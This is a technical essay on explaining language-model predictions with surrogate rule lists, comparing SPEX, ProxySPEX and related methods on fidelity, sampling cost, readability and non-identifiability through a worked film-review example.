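AND-OR surrogates share LIME's weakness, because the extraction does not guarantee that the shortened list will match the model's score on the full prompt. A simple remedy is to report the gap. The explanation of the film review could list the constant, the two rules and a remainder of 0.3 for all the deleted rules, so that they add up to the model's score of 2.3.

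### What to report for one prompt

No single cutoff separates good surrogates from bad ones. Burger argues that the acceptable error depends on the application and its consequences, and *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends choosing a metric that fits the purpose of the explanation. A report should therefore give enough numbers for readers to judge the surrogate for their own purpose. At a minimum, these are:

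- the number of units, the number of rules kept and the threshold for keeping them
- the model's scores on the full and the empty prompt, and the surrogate's error on the full prompt, in log-odds and as a share of the difference between the two scores
- R² and the root mean squared error with all masks weighted equally
- the same two figures with a stated weighting that favours nearly complete prompts, such as a 90% chance of keeping each unit
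- the largest error and the mask on which it occurs, or the largest error found if the tester scored only a sample of masks
- the R² of a model with one weight per unit, fitted and tested under each of the two weightings
- the share of masks with the same decision, if the explanation is about the model's choice, next to the share that a constant would achieve

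## Checking long prompts with a sample of masks

A prompt of 100 units has 2^100 masks, or about 1.3 × 10^30. Even at a thousand masks per second, filling the score table would take about 4 × 10^19 years. For long prompts the tester therefore has to fit the surrogate to the scores of some masks and check it on others.

### Why the test masks must be separate

A surrogate with enough rules can fit almost any scores. For 100 units, there are 5,050 possible AND rules on one or two units. Together with the constant, these rules are usually enough to match the scores on 5,000 random masks exactly, even if those scores are random numbers.

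The same thing can happen with the film review, whose units are "dull" (1), "boring" (2) and "truly" (3). Suppose the tester scores only the empty prompt and the three single words. A surrogate with a constant of −1.0 and weights of 2.0, 2.0 and 0.1 matches all four scores, so its R² on them is 1. On the other four masks it is off by 2.0, −1.0, 0 and 0.8, which gives an R² of −3.2. A negative R² means always predicting the average score would have been better.

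The test masks also must not be used for any other decision, such as how many rules to keep. A common solution is to make these decisions by cross-validation, which splits the fitting masks into parts and tries each setting on the part left out of the fit.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose the tester decides in advance that an error above 0.5 log-odds is large, draws m masks at random, and finds no large error. If a share q of all masks were bad, the chance of this result would be

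(1 − q)^m

This falls to 5% when q is about 3/m, because the natural log of 0.05 is about −3. So with 95% confidence, fewer than 3/m of the masks are bad. The limit is 0.3% for 1,000 test masks and 0.03% for 10,000. If ten of the test masks show a large error, the limit rises to about 17/m.

The sample doesn't limit how large the surrogate's error could be on the worst mask. At 100 units, 0.03% of the masks is about 4 × 10^26, and the full prompt could be one of them. A random sample will almost never include the full prompt, so the tester has to score it separately, along with any other mask of special interest.

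A sample can also miss an entire rule. An AND rule on ten units fires on one mask in 1,024, so 1,000 test masks have a 38% chance of missing it. For a rule on 20 units, even 10,000 masks have a 99% chance of missing it. The tester can reduce this risk by keeping each unit with 90% probability. The ten-unit rule then fires on about 35% of the masks, and the 3/m limit applies to masks drawn this way.

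### Why SPEX avoids fitting AND effects directly

Fitting AND rules to a sample is hard because their effects amplify noise. Some noise comes from the model's scores, for example when the tester estimates them from repeated runs. The many small effects that a short surrogate leaves out also act like noise.

Chen and colleagues proved that the variance of this noise doubles with each unit in a rule, so at order 10 its standard deviation is 32 times that of a single score. *Learning to Understand* (2024) still presents an algorithm that recovers a few large AND effects directly, along with a version of it designed to tolerate noise. Kang and colleagues, some of whom also wrote that paper, say the algorithm fails in practice because of the amplified noise.

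Their own method, SPEX, first writes the scores in a different form, called the Fourier or parity form:

v(mask) = Σ F(S) · (−1)^(number of units in S that the mask keeps), over all sets S

Each term adds F(S) when the mask keeps an even number of the set's units and subtracts it when the number is odd. A coefficient is the average of all the scores in the full table, each multiplied by +1 or −1 by the same rule. With ten units, averaging reduces the noise in each coefficient to 1/32 of the noise in a score, whereas the AND effect on all ten units has 32 times the noise of a score.

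The film review has these coefficients:

| Set | Parity coefficient | AND effect |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.825 | −1.0 |
| {1} dull | −0.775 | 2.0 |
| {2} boring | −0.525 | 2.0 |
| {3} truly | −0.325 | 0.1 |
| {1,2} | −0.475 | −2.0 |
| {1,3} | 0.275 | 1.0 |
| {2,3} | 0.025 | 0.0 |
| {1,2,3} | −0.025 | 0.2 |

Parity terms are hard to read. The coefficient for "dull" and "boring" lowers the score when the mask keeps both words or neither, and raises it when the mask keeps exactly one. SPEX therefore converts the coefficients back at the end:

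I(S) = (−2)^|S| · Σ F(T), over all sets T that contain S

For "dull" and "truly" this gives 4 × (0.275 − 0.025) = 1.0, the AND effect calculated earlier. The conversion also multiplies errors, so an error of 0.01 in the coefficient of a five-unit set changes that set's AND effect by 0.32. SPEX is robust because it discards the many small coefficients before the conversion.

A single AND rule on d units takes 2^d terms in parity form, as Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*. If the rule covers ten units and has an effect of 3, each of its 1,024 coefficients is about 0.003 in size. SPEX is unlikely to find coefficients this small, so it suits prompts whose strong rules involve few units.

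### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large and chooses its masks so that it can find them without checking every set.

1. **Choose a block of masks.** Draw eight random patterns, each a selection of units. For every combination of these patterns, make a mask that keeps the units found in an odd number of them. This gives 2^8 = 256 masks.
2. **Turn the scores into sums.** A Fourier transform of the 256 scores produces 256 sums, and each coefficient of the full table belongs to exactly one of them. At 100 units every sum contains 2^92 coefficients, almost all of them close to zero. If 100 coefficients are large, each has about a 68% chance of being the only large one in its sum.
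3. **Flip some units.** Take a fixed selection of units and switch them between kept and masked in all 256 masks, then score the masks again. A coefficient keeps its size but changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the flipped units. Repeating this with about 40 selections gives each large coefficient a sequence of signs.
4. **Decode the signs.** The selections come from a BCH code, an error-correcting code that engineers use to recover messages from noisy channels. Here the message is the set of units. Basic decoding is certain to succeed if the number of units in the set plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. It can therefore identify a pair despite three wrong signs, but a five-unit set only if every sign is right. A refined version uses how clear each sign is and can sometimes correct more errors.
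5. **Subtract and repeat.** SPEX uses three independent blocks, so a coefficient that shares its sum with another large one in one block is often alone in a different block. Subtracting each coefficient it finds from the sums can leave others alone, and SPEX continues until it finds no more.

For prompts of 93 to 215 units, this takes 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 model calls, where 41 counts the original masks and 40 flipped versions. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of about 20,000 calls for 100 units. Using six patterns instead of eight reduces the total to 7,872 calls, but it leaves only 64 sums per block, so large coefficients share sums more often. Because all the masks are known in advance, the tester can run them in parallel.

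Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when the scores lack a sparse structure. Held-out masks are needed to detect this failure, because the decoding may not show how much it has missed.

### Fitting trees to save model calls

ProxySPEX needs fewer calls because it trains a fast stand-in for the language model. Butler and colleagues score random masks and fit gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are long series of small decision trees, each predicting the error left by the earlier ones. The trees' parity coefficients are easy to compute exactly.

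The calculation starts at each tree's leaves, where the only coefficient is a constant. At a split, each set's new coefficient is the average of its coefficients in the two branches. Half the difference between them becomes the coefficient of the same set with the splitting unit added.

For example, a tree might output 1 whenever the mask keeps "dull". Without "dull", it outputs 1 if the mask keeps "boring" and −1 if it doesn't. This is the OR rule from the film review plus the constant of −1. The calculation gives a coefficient of 0.5 for the empty set and −0.5 for "dull", "boring" and the pair. Butler and colleagues add up the coefficients of all the trees and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in their tests. They also refit the sizes by regression if that lowers the cross-validation error.

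In the example, the coefficients for the two single words are as large as the pair's coefficient. Boosted trees learn such structures well, because splitting on one word already reduces the error and the next split can build on it. They struggle when a large term appears without terms for subsets of its units. They performed poorly in a simulation that used only ten random five-unit parity terms, because splitting on a single unit in such a function gives almost no information about which split to make next.

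ProxySPEX therefore depends on the subsets of large high-order terms also having large coefficients. To test this, Butler and colleagues took the sets with the largest coefficients and removed each unit in turn. On average, more than 80% of the resulting smaller sets were also among those with the largest coefficients.

That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing the unit from a one-unit set leaves the empty set, which is nearly always on the list. A list with the constant, 80 single units and 19 pairs made from other units would score 81%, even though none of its pairs has a companion. A second measure in the paper's appendix addresses this problem. It is the percentage of sets that one can build up one unit at a time without leaving the list, and it is close to 100%.

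The evidence comes from 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images. The models were DistilBERT, a small language model trained here to judge sentiment, and CLIP, which matches images with text. The finding may not hold for large generative models. The researchers first ran SPEX until its R² exceeded 0.9, so the finding describes approximations that already fit well.

AND-OR rules would produce some of this structure anyway, because a single AND or OR rule has parity coefficients of equal size for every non-empty subset of its units.

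Converting the result into a mixed AND-OR list is harder. The paper gives formulas for lists made only of AND rules and lists made only of OR rules. The usual search for a mixture adjusts a separate number for every mask, which is impossible with 100 units. A long-prompt surrogate may therefore need many AND rules to express what one OR rule could.

### How well the surrogates predict new masks

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews with DistilBERT, and on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and DROP with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions involve counting or arithmetic on a passage. The units were sentences in HotpotQA and words in the film reviews and DROP. For some of the length groups, the table compares SPEX's average R² on 10,000 random masks per prompt with that of the better of two methods that give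 each unit a single weight.

| Dataset | Number of units | SPEX | One weight per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Film reviews | 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Film reviews | 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| DROP | 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
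| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The paper's headline improvement of about 20% doesn't show how much variation remains unexplained. On the longest HotpotQA prompts, SPEX improves R² by 19%, from 0.53 to 0.63, but leaves 37% of the variation unexplained. On DROP passages of 256 to 511 words, it leaves about half unexplained, and its R² is only 0.04 higher than with single weights. By this measure, SPEX gives a useful approximation of the small sentiment classifier but a rough one of the generative model.

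The perfect result on the shortest reviews is less impressive than it looks, because many of the test masks must also have been used to fit the surrogate. SPEX draws more than 16,000 masks even for an eight-word prompt, which has only 256 different masks. For prompts of up to 14 words, its sample is larger than the entire score table.

SPEX's main advantage at moderate lengths is speed. On HotpotQA prompts of 16 to 31 sentences, a surrogate that considers every group of up to three sentences reached 0.72, compared with 0.67 for SPEX. At 32 to 63 sentences, a surrogate that considers every pair reached 0.59, compared with 0.57 for SPEX. These exhaustive methods become too slow to run on longer prompts.

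Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on 1,000 held-out masks per prompt:

- 20 film reviews of 256 to 512 words
- 50 HotpotQA prompts of 64 to 128 sentences
- 50 DROP passages of 256 to 512 words
- 50 captioned images with 60 to 85 units

For the two question-answering datasets, the main text lists 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but the appendix lists a 3-billion-parameter one. For an input of n units, the fitting samples contained 2 to 8 times n · log₂(n) masks, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 units. ProxySPEX's R² was roughly 15% to 25% higher than that of LASSO with one weight per unit.

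This gain is also relative. Applying it to the single-weight results from the SPEX study would give an R² of about 0.71 to 0.78 for the film reviews, 0.61 to 0.66 for HotpotQA and 0.51 to 0.55 for DROP. These are only estimates, because the prompts and perhaps the models differ between the two studies.

ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth of the model calls, which would be about 2,000 calls for a prompt of 100 units. This comparison used a BERT-type sentiment model and CLIP, so the reduction is less certain for generative models. Fitting the trees also takes time, so ProxySPEX was about 3 times faster overall for the sentiment model and 5 times faster for CLIP.

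At the speed of the 14-billion-parameter model in the legal study, SPEX's 31,488 calls would take 2 to 8 hours, and ProxySPEX's 2,000 calls would take 8 to 29 minutes. Checking the ProxySPEX surrogate on 10,000 masks would take 39 minutes to 2.4 hours, which is longer than fitting it. Using 1,000 test masks would make the check ten times faster, but the upper limit on the share of bad masks would be ten times higher.

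### Newer methods

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) also fits boosted trees but reads the interactions directly from the ends of the branches. This makes deeper trees practical because it avoids the parity step, in which the computation can grow as 4^d for trees of depth d. The paper's method, ProxySHAP, can also use the differences between the real scores and the trees' predictions to correct the result.

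The correction is noisy for large groups of units. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 units, or when the number of calls is far above n^(k−1), where n is the number of units in the prompt and k is the largest group size. For groups of up to three in a prompt of 100 units, that means far more than 10,000 calls.

Across 54 datasets, 32 of them from one collection of tabular data, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX. Most of these errors concern Shapley and Banzhaf interactions, which average a group's joint effect over many masks, so they don't directly measure how well a surrogate reproduces scores. In a test closer to a long prompt, the researchers explained CLIP's output for 200 captioned images with about 60 to 72 units, using 1,000 to 100,000 calls. ProxySHAP without the correction gave better explanations than ProxySPEX for the same effort, and an evaluation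 by R² gave a similar result. Adding the correction took about ten times as long and didn't improve the explanations.

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) uses boosted trees to select parity terms with an odd number of units, because Shapley values depend only on those terms. This makes it efficient for scoring single units, but it can't reconstruct the model's scores because it omits the even terms.

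Erginbas and colleagues return to finding AND effects directly and choose each new mask based on earlier scores. Hiding "truly" in the film review lowers the score from 2.3 to 1.0, so the effects of all AND rules containing "truly" add up to 1.3. The algorithm keeps dividing such groups of rules and drops any group whose effects add up to zero. For s rules on at most d units, the number of calls grows with s · d · log(n/d), and searching for AND effects directly avoids the 2^d parity terms.

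The algorithm assumes that the scores are free of noise and that the effects in a group do not cancel. Both assumptions are doubtful for language models. For example, hiding "boring" lowers the score by only 0.2, because its rules include effects of 2.0 and −2.0, which cancel. A search that treated 0.2 as noise would discard both effects. The researchers tested the algorithm on networks from digital circuits and metabolism, and left noisy scores as an open problem.

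### Larger models

None of these papers reports an R² for a language model with more than 8 billion parameters. The closest is a case study in which Kang and colleagues applied SPEX to GPT-4o mini, a closed OpenAI model. They gave it a trolley problem with the trolley heading away from the people on the track, and asked whether it is true that one should not pull the lever. The correct answer is "True", but the model chose "False" 92% of the time. The score was the difference in log-probability between the two answers.

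SPEX found a strong negative interaction among four words: "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) later reported that replacing all four with synonyms reduced the failure rate to nearly zero, while replacing only "trolley" had little effect. This is good evidence that the four words matter together, though also replacing four other words for comparison would make it stronger. The test doesn't measure how well the surrogate predicts GPT-4o mini's scores on new masks.

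Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, also consider the evidence for SPEX incomplete, although Yu is one of SPEX's authors. They grade explanation methods on five levels of evidence and rate SPEX "partial" on three and "unaddressed" on two. One criticism is that researchers have tested it on only a handful of datasets, and they would like to see dozens.

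## What fidelity costs in readability

Adding rules to a surrogate usually brings its scores closer to the model's, but it also gives people more to read. The table shows this trade-off for the film review with the words "dull" (1), "boring" (2) and "truly" (3). It gives the fidelity of four kinds of surrogate, measured as R² over all eight masks, by number of rules, adding the strongest terms first and not counting the constant.

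| Terms | AND-OR rules | AND rules only | Parity terms | One weight per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.716 | −0.10 | 0.468 | 0.468 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.443 | 0.682 | 0.682 |
| 3 | 0.996 | 0.716 | 0.858 | 0.764 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.988 | 0.940 | |
| 5 | | 0.996 | 0.999 | |
| 6 | | 1 | 0.9995 | |
| 7 | | | 1 | |

The first two AND-OR rules provide nearly all the fidelity, and the other two together add only 0.012, so two is a sensible place to stop. AND rules alone need two more rules to reach the same values, because it takes three of them to replace the OR rule. The model with one weight per word stops at 0.764 because there are no more words to add. The example was designed to have an AND-OR pattern, so the order of the columns doesn't show how the methods would rank on real prompts.

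The parity curve never falls as terms are added, because each parity coefficient has its best-fitting size whichever other terms the surrogate keeps. This isn't true of AND effects, so adding a rule can lower R². With "dull" as its only rule, the AND surrogate fits the scores worse than a constant equal to their average.

### Measured curves

Butler and colleagues measured such a curve for the parity terms that ProxySPEX extracts from its boosted trees. Even their smallest setting, 500 trees of depth three, could produce roughly 32,000 terms. About 200 terms were enough to keep the fidelity of the full set on both film reviews and captioned images.

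That result is relative to the unshortened surrogate. If all the terms reproduce 75% of the variation in the model's scores, the best 200 also reproduce about 75%. The curve therefore shows that shortening the surrogate loses little fidelity, but not that the full surrogate reproduces the model's scores well.

Surrogates with one weight per unit stop gaining fidelity as the number of scored masks grows, while the fidelity of ProxySPEX keeps rising. They also aren't always shorter than a parity list. For the film reviews, which all had more than 200 words, a full list of word weights could be longer than the parity list, but for the captioned images the parity list was at least twice as long as the list of weights.

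A November 2026 study of essay scoring shows a steeper trade-off. In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) trained six models based on the language model DeBERTa to mark school essays, one for each combination of three writing prompts and two traits, "Expression" and "Conventions". To explain the models, they described each essay by 61 features, such as sentence length and vocabulary, and tried four ways of predicting the model's mark from them.

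| Surrogate | What it uses | R² across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Theory-based groups | six averages of related features | 0.33–0.57 |
| Clusters | three to ten averages of correlated features | 0.26–0.55 |
| Factors | up to eight statistical factors | 0.43–0.86 |
| Random forest | all 61 features, 100 decision trees | 0.81–0.95 |

Hemenway and Wolfe tested only the random forest on essays it had not seen. The other figures come from the essays used for fitting, which makes them higher than they would be on new essays, so the real gap is probably larger. If they had chosen the theory-based groups for their readability, they would have left 43% to 67% of the variation in the marks unexplained.

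But the random forest isn't readable, because each of its trees can have up to 1,024 endpoints. Hemenway and Wolfe therefore needed a second method, based on Shapley values, to rank the features the forest used. People read that ranking as the explanation, but the R² of 0.81 to 0.95 was measured for the forest.

It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from grouping. The three grouped surrogates were linear and the forest was not, and Hemenway and Wolfe acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of grouping from that of linearity. A linear model on all 61 features would have helped. Their R² measures fit across thousands of different essays rather than masks of one prompt, so it is not comparable with the ProxySPEX figures.

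### The same scores in different kinds of rule

The number of terms also depends on how a term is defined. A parity term on five units turns into 31 AND rules and a constant, and translating an AND rule on five units into parity terms lengthens the list just as much. The list of 200 terms from ProxySPEX may not grow much in translation, because it usually already includes the smaller subsets of a large term.

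Parity terms are convenient for the algorithm but awkward for people to read. Suppose a reader wants to know what happens when the mask hides "boring" in the full review. In a model with one weight per word, the answer is a single number. With AND-OR rules, the reader checks which rules stop firing, and in the two-rule surrogate none do. In parity form, four terms change sign, and the reader has to add them up before and after the change to find that the score falls by 0.2.

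In one case study, Butler and colleagues converted their parity terms to AND effects to explain how pairs of training images influenced an image classifier, and displayed the strongest pair for each test image. For a picture of a frog, the pair that was supposed to reinforce each other consisted of redundant bird images, because larger groups containing the same birds had strong effects. Showing only the strongest rules makes an explanation readable, but the omitted rules can change how the displayed ones should be interpreted.

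A fidelity figure should therefore describe the rules that readers see. If a paper measures R² with 200 rules but prints only the ten strongest, the relevant figure is the R² of those ten.

### How many rules people can use

No study in this literature has tested people on 200 AND-OR rules. The closest evidence on length comes from *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, in which Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people lists of two, five or ten if-then lines. The lines described which foods or medicines would suit imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge.

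Each line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each newly defined concept added about six. Longer lists did not clearly reduce accuracy. If the time kept growing at the same rate, a 200-line list would take more than three minutes per question, but the longest list tested had only 10 lines.

The experimental task was also easier in some ways than reading a surrogate. People could look for the one line that applied, whereas readers of an AND-OR surrogate have to find every rule that fires and add the effects. Lage and colleagues excluded everyone who failed the practice questions. Of the 150 people recruited for each of the two experiments on length, this left 59 in one and 69 in the other. Their verification questions never required anyone to distinguish "at least one" from "exactly one", so they provide no evidence that people can read parity terms.

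Questions about changes were the hardest. In the experiments on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to judge whether changing the input would change the answer than to make a simple prediction, and they made more mistakes. This matters for surrogates because their rules are supposed to answer questions of this kind, such as what would happen if a word were missing.

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 people to predict an AI's classifications of wines and mushrooms using a decision tree, linear weights or both. The weights helped most with the wines, where the attributes had roughly linear effects, and the tree helped most with the mushrooms. People found the tree, but not the weights, harder to use from memory than on screen.

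In an earlier part of the study, 24 students explained their reasoning aloud. Some of those using weights ignored small contributions and roughly added up the rest, and one found it hard to decide when the total was close to zero. People reading an AND-OR list may also ignore small contributions and estimate the total. They would then be using a shorter and less accurate surrogate than the one whose fidelity the researchers measured.

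Higher fidelity helps only if people can use it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people curves with a highlighted region and asked them to predict how a simulated AI would classify each curve. The AI's decision depended on whether a short stretch of the curve was a peak or a valley. The researchers controlled how much of the highlighted region overlapped with that stretch.

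| Overlap with the true region | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, but the drop to 70% was clear. Even with perfect highlighting, only 14 of 51 people could name the pattern the AI used. Overlap on highlighted curves is a different measure from the R² of a set of rules, so these percentages don't translate into a cutoff for surrogates. But they make it doubtful that a reader would benefit from adding a third rule in the film review, where it raises R² from 0.988 to 0.996.

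A readable explanation can also make people trust an AI too much. The review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that rule-based explanations often made users rely more on an AI's predictions, even when those predictions were wrong.

There is no evidence that people understand SPEX's output. In their five-level assessment, Sanchez and Yu rate SPEX "unaddressed" on the level concerning whether the people involved would understand the output in the same way. This rating is the two researchers' judgement and does not come from a test with users. They write that combinations of words remain hard for researchers to interpret. The SPEX study compared its output with facts that human annotators had marked as relevant, but the annotators listed those facts individually, without marking combinations.

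Their positive example uses a related method, iterative random forests, which produced combinations of genes that might contribute to a heart disease. Cardiovascular biologists reviewed the combinations without knowing which were top-ranked, middling or random. Laboratory experiments later confirmed four of the five suggestions tested. A similar test for AND-OR rules could mix the strongest rules for a prompt with random ones and ask people to predict the model's response to new masks.

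### Anchors, trees and Boolean formulas

Other explanations of single predictions avoid the addition. An anchor is a condition that is enough to keep the model's decision the same, almost regardless of the rest of the input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, score it by two numbers:

- **Precision** is the share of altered inputs satisfying the condition on which the model makes its original decision. They required at least 95%.
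- **Coverage** is the share of all altered inputs that satisfy the condition.

In the film review, "dull" is an anchor for the answer "negative". The model prefers "negative" on all four masks that keep the word, so precision is 100%, and those are half of the masks, so coverage is 50%. (The original method replaces the other words with similar ones instead of masking them.)

The Boolean formula "dull or boring" covers the remaining masks, so it matches the model's decision on all eight. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025), which uses rule sets of this type to choose whom to treat, measures their complexity by the total number of conditions in all the rules. This total is a better measure of reading effort than the number of rules, since one rule may contain two words and another ten.

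A local decision tree tests one word at a time. For the review, it could first check whether the mask keeps "dull". If so, it checks "truly" and predicts 2.2 or 1.0. If not, it checks "boring" and predicts 1.05 or −0.95. The reader follows one path without adding up any numbers. But trees become long when many words contribute separately. A tree may need 1,024 endpoints to reproduce exactly the independent effects of ten words, which a weighted sum can represent with ten weights.

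The next table compares these formats on the film review. Anchors and formulas produce one of two outcomes, not a score, so the last column gives their R² when each outcome is assigned its best-fitting score.

| Explanation | Conditions | Agreement with the decision | R² on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor "dull" | 1 | 100%, on half of the masks | at most 0.47 |
| Formula "dull or boring" | 2 | 100% | at most 0.82 |
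| Tree with three questions | 3 | 100% | 0.997 |
| Two-rule AND-OR surrogate | 4 | 100% | 0.988 |

All four explanations match the model's decisions perfectly, yet their R² ranges from below 0.5 to almost 1. Both standards are valid, but an anchor shows whether the decision would stay the same, while R² measures how well a surrogate reproduces the strength of the model's preference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, treats anchors as a borderline case because they assign no numerical weight to any feature. A precision of 95% therefore cannot be ranked against an R² of 0.95. A tree that predicts scores, however, can be plotted on the same curve as AND-OR rules if the tester uses the same masks for both.

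Anchors did well in a 2018 user study with 26 students who had some training in machine learning. The students predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs and could answer "I don't know". Depending on the task, they were right on 93% to 100% of the cases they answered after seeing one anchor, compared with 58% to 98% after seeing one LIME explanation. With anchors they answered fewer questions, but answered faster. Later research is less clear, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues cite a broader study in which LIME helped people more than rules did.

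Anchors gain readability by giving up coverage, which was only 1% to 29% in simulations on three tabular datasets. They also grow long when the model is nearly undecided. For one person whom the model gave a 57% probability of earning more than $50,000, the anchor needed nine conditions. An AND-OR surrogate does not grow in this way, because moving every score closer to zero by the same amount changes only the surrogate's constant.

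### Using a readable model from the start

For high-stakes decisions, some of this trade-off may be avoidable. If a short decision tree or rule list makes the decision, the model is its own explanation, so there is no fidelity gap. A surrogate with an R² of 0.95 leaves 5% of the variation in the model's scores unexplained, and the person affected by a decision cannot know whether the unexplained part mattered in their case.

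Researchers are still developing such models. *Literati* (2026) presents compact trees in which each question tests a single feature, so a person can trace a prediction by hand. *RuleChef* (2026) uses a language model's knowledge of a task to write text-matching rules that people can edit. One of its rules for finding dates was right in 95% of 362 matches, but a rule for initials was right in only 35% of 17 matches. These figures measure how well the rules do the task, not how closely they imitate the language model.

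The main objection to readable models is that they may be less accurate. Ribeiro and colleagues argued in 2018 that almost no readable rule system suits text or images, because there are too many possible features. That still seems right for open-ended questions, although *RuleChef* shows that rules can handle some narrow text tasks. For essay scoring, Hemenway and Wolfe note that older systems based on named features were easier to inspect, and that newer language models do not outperform traditional methods on every task. Their study did not train a readable model on the human marks, so it does not show how much accuracy a school would give up by using one.

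A rule-based model that makes the decision itself can also be too long to follow, since two hundred rules are as hard to read there as in a surrogate. For a narrow task with features that people can name, it makes sense to try a short readable model first and measure the loss in accuracy. This does not help an auditor who has to explain a language model already in use.

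## Different rule lists that fit equally well

A short list of rules can match a model's scores closely while another list of the same length matches them just as closely and leads to a different explanation. The smallest example has two words, each of which adds 1 to the score whether or not the other is present. Two surrogates match these scores exactly:

| Units kept | Model's score | List A: +1 for {1}, +1 for {2} | List B: +1 for OR {1,2}, +1 for AND {1,2} |
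|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {2} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {1,2} | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 1 |

Under list A, each word adds one point on its own. Under list B, either word is enough for the first point, and the second point requires both. Both lists have two rules, and the sum of absolute effects, which the extraction minimises, is 2 for both. No further masks could distinguish the lists, because a two-word prompt has only these four.

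*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this problem non-identifiability and describes it as more serious than ordinary statistical error. The paper points out that choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do, does not always leave only one. Here the two lists are equally simple by every measure the extraction uses.

A milder version arises when someone adds a third rule to the film-review surrogate, which already has an OR rule on "dull" and "boring" and an AND rule on "dull" and "truly". Adding a rule of 0.1 for "truly" alone leaves one error of 0.2, on the full prompt. Adding an AND rule of 0.2 on all three words instead leaves an error of 0.1 on each of the four masks that keep "truly". The squared errors sum to 0.04 either way, so both lists have an R² of 0.996. But "truly" has a small effect on its own in the first list, while in the second it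 affects the score only in combination with other words.

### How common ties are

Ties also occur in real rule lists. An extraction may reach the lowest possible sum of absolute effects with a list that gives two single words positive effects. Lowering both effects by a small amount t and raising the effects of the AND and OR rules on that pair by t each then leaves every prediction the same, because the four changes cancel on every mask.

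The single-word rules lose 2t of strength. If one of the pair rules were negative, the total would fall, which is impossible at the minimum. So the pair rules gain 2t, and the new list has the same total as the old one. The argument also works for two negative effects, so any fully optimised list with two single-word rules of the same sign has equally good alternatives.

Choosing the list with fewer rules breaks some of these ties, since the exchange often turns two rules into three or four. It doesn't break the tie in the two-word example, where both lists have two rules.

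If the tester allows only AND rules, the formula gives exactly one effect for each set of words. This result is unique only because the tester ruled out the alternatives in advance. For the film review, using only AND rules brings back the effect of −2.0 that corrects for double counting.

### Two runs on the same model

In 2024, Chen and colleagues showed how much the lists can differ in practice by extracting rules twice from the same BERT model for the same sentence. Each run started from different random values of γ, the numbers that set the split. They took the 100 strongest AND rules and the 100 strongest OR rules from each run and measured how many the two runs shared.

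| Model | Shared AND rules | Shared OR rules |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| BERT-large | 17.8% | 20.9% |

They summarise this as "only 21% overlap", the highest of the four figures. Their prompts had eight to ten units. With ten units, there are 1,023 possible rules of each kind, so two random lists of 100 would share about 10%. The AND rules of BERT-base would then overlap hardly more than expected by chance.

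Comparing lists of 100 rules probably overstates the disagreement, because the lists include many weak rules that a tiny change can add or remove. Still, in the published example for BERT-large, the top five rules also differed between the two runs.

Chen and colleagues explain the result by "two local minima with similar loss values". This explanation cannot be right for the basic objective. Each effect is a linear function of the γ values, so the sum of absolute effects is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points.

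Suppose run A stopped at a split with a sum of 12, and run B found one with a sum of 10. On the straight line from A to B, the sum is at most 11.8 a tenth of the way along and at most 11.98 a hundredth of the way along. Better splits therefore exist arbitrarily close to A, so A is not a local minimum. This remains true with the small corrections to the scores, because the effects are also linear in the corrections, and the corrections only have to stay within fixed limits.

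The two runs must therefore have found tied splits or stopped before reaching the minimum. The starting values make an early stop plausible. Chen and colleagues drew each γ from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The effect of a rule on ten units combines 1,024 of these values, so it starts with random noise with a standard deviation of 32. If the search ends early, some of that noise stays in the list.

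A tester can check whether the two runs reached the minimum by averaging their γ values. If both did, the averaged split has the same sum. If its sum is lower than both, neither run had finished. Linear-programming software finds the exact minimum and can easily handle a ten-unit prompt, which has 1,024 γ values. This removes the errors of an unfinished search, but not any ties between splits with the same minimum sum.

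### Keeping the rules that several models share

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, cautioned that a match might mean little, because the effects could be "just a mathematical transformation" of the scores. They argued that real concepts should recur across inputs and across models trained for the same task, and reported that they did in networks for tables, images and 3D shapes.

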